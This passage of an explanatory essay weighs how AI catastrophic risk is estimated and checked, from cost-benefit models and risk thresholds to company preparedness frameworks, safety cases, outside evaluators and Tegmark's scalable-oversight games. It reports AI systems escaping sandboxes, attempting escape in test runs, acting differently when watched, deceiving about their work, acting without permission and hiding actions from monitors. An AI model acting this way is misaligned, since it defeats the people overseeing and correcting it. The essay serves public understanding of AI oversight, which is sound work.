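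People would choose different launch dates. Bostrom notes that those who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while the young and healthy lose less by waiting. But age doesn't determine a person's view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who gives his age as 58, wonders whether AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

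### Lower stakes and other uses for the money

Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Including them seems to make almost any delay worthwhile, because extinction would prevent so many lives. David Thorstad argues that people who reason this way often exaggerate the stakes. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries, since 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on adds up to 4. Removing this century's risk would raise the total to only five, because the risk in later centuries would remain.

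Anyone who claims a gain of millions of years has to argue that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there. A well-designed superintelligence might do this, but then the argument depends on an optimistic prediction about AI as well as a pessimistic one. Thorstad's point doesn't affect Shulman and Thornley's case, which doesn't count benefits to future generations.

Money spent on AI safety could instead go to other causes. If malaria charities could go on saving lives at Wilkinson's $2,000 each, $10 billion would save five million people. To match that, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 1,600, about 200 times the reduction that would justify the spending by the American government's standard. This stricter comparison is appropriate for a donor who can give to any cause. A government should compare the safety programme with whatever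 it would otherwise have funded, such as a road.

Regulators who work on preventing an AI catastrophe have less time for fraud, discrimination and unsafe medical software. Those harms are happening now, and regulators can more easily tell whether a remedy for them works. Some measures, such as independent testing and rules for reporting accidents, help with both kinds of harm. When a measure helps only against a catastrophe, its advocates should weigh its benefits against the present harms it would leave untreated.

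### Numerical limits on risk

Some industries avoid repeating these calculations by agreeing on a risk threshold. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to the reactor's core, and 1 in 100,000 for an early, large release of radioactivity. If 400 reactors only just met the first benchmark, there would be about one damaged core every 25 years on average. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe set a stricter limit of about one in a billion flight hours for any single type of failure that would destroy an airliner.

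For AI, Russell's strict figure for a tolerable risk was one in a billion, whereas Growiec and Prettner's is 0.28%, nearly three million times higher. Part of the gap exists because Growiec and Prettner weigh the risk against extraordinary growth, while a limit like Russell's requires builders to meet a safety condition first, whatever the benefits.

Setting a limit on failures is much easier than showing that a system meets it. Showing a failure rate below one in a billion with 95% confidence, the standard applied to the Moon's strangelets, takes about three billion independent trials without a failure. Aircraft makers can't fly a prototype for three billion hours, so they measure how often each part fails, install backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time, calculate the risk for the whole aircraft, and check the result against decades of flight records.

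AI developers have no such list of parts with known failure rates, and a trial helps only if it resembles the conditions that matter. Shulman and Thornley describe an AI system that researchers trained to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the system still ran to the right. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no number of trials with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this. They also cite systems that behaved differently when observed. A superintelligence that could tell a test from real use might pass every trial and still be dangerous.

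For this reason, Leonie Koessler and her colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies should not rely mainly on direct estimates of risk. Companies would first decide how much risk was acceptable, then work out which abilities would make a system riskier than that, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon. They would test for those abilities and add safeguards when a system had them. Tests for abilities are more reliable than estimates of catastrophe, but companies would still have to judge how likely disaster is if a system has a given ability.

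### Why a check can be worthwhile when a halt is not

When nobody can establish a risk precisely, learning more about it may be very valuable. As an invented example, suppose a new AI system has a 1% chance of being dangerous. It would bring benefits of $1 trillion if safe and do $50 trillion of damage if dangerous. A $1 billion test catches half of all dangerous systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, and the developer shelves any system that fails.

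| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | $990 billion | $500 billion | $490 billion |
| Shelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test, and release only if it passes | $940 billion | $250 billion | about $690 billion |

Shelving the system would give up $490 billion, so the risk does not justify a halt. But the test increases the net value by about $200 billion, even though it misses half the dangerous systems. The developer could spend far more than $1 billion on it and still gain.

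If the chance of danger rises to 3%, releasing the system untested would lose $530 billion on average, so a cautious government would forbid it. With the test, the same system is worth about $170 billion. At higher levels of risk, only a test can justify going ahead, so people who want to build AI have their own reason to support good tests.

A poor test may be useless. If the test in the first example failed 30% of safe systems, the benefits lost by acting on its results would outweigh the damage prevented, and the developer would do better to ignore it.

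Bostrom adds tests to one of his models. Before any testing, the chance that a new system will cause a catastrophe might be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, which averages 50%. The probability of failing a test equals the system's true risk. If the system doesn't change, a single pass lowers the average to about 20%, and three passes in a row lower it to about 9%. Tests like this can expose very dangerous systems, but they don't distinguish well between a 10% risk and a 20% one, and they could never show that a risk was one in a million.

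Tests can improve the decision about when to launch an AI system. Under the best policy Bostrom finds, developers don't fix a launch date in advance. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. He adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

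## What AI developers check today

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could help design its successor, which could help design the next one, a process researchers call *recursive self-improvement*. OpenAI is therefore pursuing this goal deliberately, as the research-community test requires, and there is some evidence that the goal is plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the speed came from AI itself.

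The companies also accept that success could do irreversible harm. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, warned on 30 November 2026 that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely".

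In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that AI developers can change the risk of disaster by how they train, test and restrict their systems. He therefore objects to comparing AI development to a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a survey answer of 5% or 10% is partly a prediction about how careful developers will be.

### Danger levels and system cards

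Most of the companies' checks test for dangerous abilities and do not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A system reaches the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High system. For a Critical system, it also needs them during development, because the system could do harm before release.

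Other companies have similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that all the policies it compared include conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate, and that companies usually test systems during training, before release and after release.

Developers publish many of their results in a *system card*, a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later but restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A Critical rating therefore requires stronger safeguards, but a company that believes it has them can still release the model.

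Anthropic has disclosed that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. This figure is useful, and a rise from one model to the next would be alarming. But it does not measure how many attempts would succeed against a real system's defences, or how often the model would try to escape outside the test.

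Developers also read the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. A plan to cheat is easier to catch if the model writes it there. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. So one of the main ways to check models may be getting weaker as they become more capable.

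Company insiders mostly decide what to do about the results. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management makes the final decision, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided this does not increase the overall risk. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes internal councils at Google DeepMind and a rule at Anthropic that sends high-risk cases to the board and a separate trust.

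PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) adds that since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI's chief research officer said this would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions. The arrangement also requires the same person to speed up research and to say when it should slow down.

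### Safety cases before training

Several of the 2026 incidents, in which AI agents accessed outside systems without permission, happened during training or testing, before release, so a check that begins shortly before release would have come too late.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier *reinforcement learning* run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a system attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so a badly chosen reward can teach it bad behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, these documents would ideally be safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case requires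 a company to explain why its evidence is enough, rather than just pass a test that may have missed the problem.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what OpenAI recommends:

- staff and AI agents review the training data, and penalise models that exploit flaws in a task to earn a reward;
- automated graders never see a model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach it to hide its reasoning;
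- developers track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set levels at which this blocks further progress;
- a monitoring system alerts someone on call and automatically pauses a run that looks dangerous;
- agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now requires a safety review before its own staff start using a research model, and another before public release. It trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an instruction. That figure doesn't include the time it takes a person or an automated system to notice the problem.

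OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that carrying out the guidelines in full would be a great improvement, but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This is sensible because attempts are much more common than disasters and a developer can learn from each one.

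### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. They are assessing whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether anyone would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's tests. Goodfire analyses what goes on inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

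All this gives outsiders far more access than the public had to the 1946 calculation about igniting the atmosphere, but Mowshowitz argues that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, they can speak only to certain staff, and none of them is responsible for checking whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

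OpenAI has reasons for some of these limits. Details of how an agent escaped could help others repeat the escape, and rivals would like to see OpenAI's training methods. Still, readers need to see enough of the evaluators' reasoning to find mistakes in it, as Kent did with Brookhaven's.

An earlier review shows the value of outside reviewers. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

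Employees are another source of independent criticism, and a dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely they can speak. The company dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, and Mediafax reports that it accused them of sharing sensitive information, including with an outside review group, without following the proper procedure. The researchers said they had acted within their duties and that their dismissal would harm those who remained. OpenAI denies firing them for raising concerns, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, staff may become more cautious about helping evaluators.

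### The Compton constant

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to go further and calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

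Tegmark and his co-authors call this probability the *Compton constant*. (They give Compton's limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in the published interview.) *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the constant. The method assumes that people will use weaker, trusted AI systems to oversee stronger, untrusted ones.

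They treat oversight as a game between a Guard and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to defeat it. Each player has an *Elo rating*, the measure of skill that chess players use. If G is the Guard's rating and H is Houdini's, then

probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins one game in eleven, or 9%.

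Engels and colleagues had language models play four such games. In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In *Debate*, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In *Backdoor Code*, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In *Wargames*, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. The researchers compared the models' results in each game with their general ability, using scores from a website where people rate chatbots' answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, though mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

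A weak Guard might do better by working in stages. It oversees a slightly stronger system, which people then trust to oversee a stronger one still. Suppose that Guards have a 400-point advantage over Houdinis of the same general ability, and that the system people want to control is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. In one step, the two effects cancel and the Guard has a 50% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points, each has a 76% chance, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With four steps of 100 points, each has an 85% chance, but the chance that all four succeed is 52%. If Guards have no advantage, adding steps lowers the overall chance of success.

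Using the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of overseeing a system 400 points stronger:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

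The failure rates in three of the games are a poor basis for predicting the fate of humanity, even though they are close to Tegmark's 90%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge several problems. They told the models to be deceptive, and a model that had learned deception might behave differently. Acting out an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. They tested one step of oversight at a time, so the totals assume that failure at one step does not make failure at the next more likely. They describe the work as a first small step and want others to try it in more realistic conditions.

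The calculation also assumes that the stronger system will try to defeat oversight. If only one superintelligence in ten would try, a 90% failure rate for oversight would mean a 9% chance of losing control. LeCun, who thinks that builders would give AI safe objectives from the start, could accept every number in the table and still expect humans to keep control. The method at least lets people dispute particular steps and repeat the experiments, which they cannot do with one person's estimate.

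Engels and colleagues add that the risk depends on how often people take it. If developers faced a 1% chance of permanently losing control each time they brought a stronger system under oversight, the total risk would reach 50% after 69 years at one attempt a year, or in less than six years at one attempt a month.

### Have the checks changed any decisions?

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a developer at a serious disadvantage, as it does when competition is close. The company could argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone less careful.

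*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, and moved resources to safety work. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI's own test agents broke out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws the agents had used and resumed training on 1 October.

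These pauses show that OpenAI will interrupt valuable work when something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence about its checks, because it searched thoroughly for flaws only after the incidents.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because internal tests found the problem before the public had the model. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI's commercial interests and its safety rules therefore both favored withholding it. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withhold a model that customers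 loved despite its safety staff's distrust.

Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training for its next major model from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve its security and the model's *alignment*, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions, and that no incident had caused it. He will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the delay is only partial, since smaller research projects continue. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day he announced the delay, so it was not obviously ruinous.

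A company that chooses to be careful can change its mind, as Anthropic did in February. Amodei wants laws for this reason, arguing in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that even one company can put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments.

So far there is little law to rely on. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. California and the European Union already impose some duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets them, but its risk assessments apply to models the company has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally. Illinois will require audits from 2028, about when OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. The usefulness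 of those audits will depend on what the auditors may see and what happens to a company that fails.

### How present practice scores

Physicists' safety reviews were most credible when they were done early, involved independent people, gave a figure that critics could test, and went to someone who could stop the work.

| Mark of a credible check | Practice in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
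| Timing | OpenAI now reviews models during training, but it tightened these reviews only after the 2026 incidents | Partly met |
| Independence | Outside groups have access at OpenAI and Anthropic; OpenAI limits theirs by time and subject, and management decides | Partly met |
| Published bound | Companies publish danger levels and test results, which do not limit the probability of a catastrophe | Not met |
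| Authority to stop | Companies can stop their own work and have done so; US regulators lack the power to block training that Amodei proposes | Mostly not met |

Nobody can yet derive a bound like the physicists' for superintelligence, but developers could publish bounds on smaller failures, such as how often an agent gets past a given set of monitors, and let outsiders try to disprove those bounds.

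Florida's attorney general has asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties have approved its safeguards. Walter Wagner made a similar request about the collider near Geneva, but CERN's physicists insisted that it was safe. OpenAI, by contrast, concedes a risk to human survival, and Florida's lawyers can cite that. In response to the motion, OpenAI said it was willing to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

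### Too weak, or unnecessary?

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and published his reasons in *The Atlantic* in October. Asianet Newsable reports his view that the company depends on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Robinson's argument is the opposite of LeCun's about turbojets, because he thinks the accidents may soon be too large to learn from.

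Some politicians think better checks are not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build such AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would be easier to judge if he said what evidence would change his mind.

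The companies' newest proposals also leave gaps. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a more capable model helps build its successors, but Anthropic itself plans to try only 14 days. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the company does not settle how to enforce the limits. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, and Pachocki admits that such figures are hard to compare between companies.

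Other critics think the companies are asking for too much. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's ideas have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also suspects that large companies would write the rules to keep competitors out. His point about officials is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers and allow appeals. His suspicion about competitors is weaker while the rules cover only the most advanced models, which small companies do not build, but it would become more serious if cheaper computing brought many more companies under those rules.

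President Trump objects that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead, if Chinese developers carried on as before. A full stop of 90 days would use up between a quarter and a half, though Amodei's waiting period would use up less because other work could continue. Amodei would pair the waiting period with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, to lengthen the American lead.
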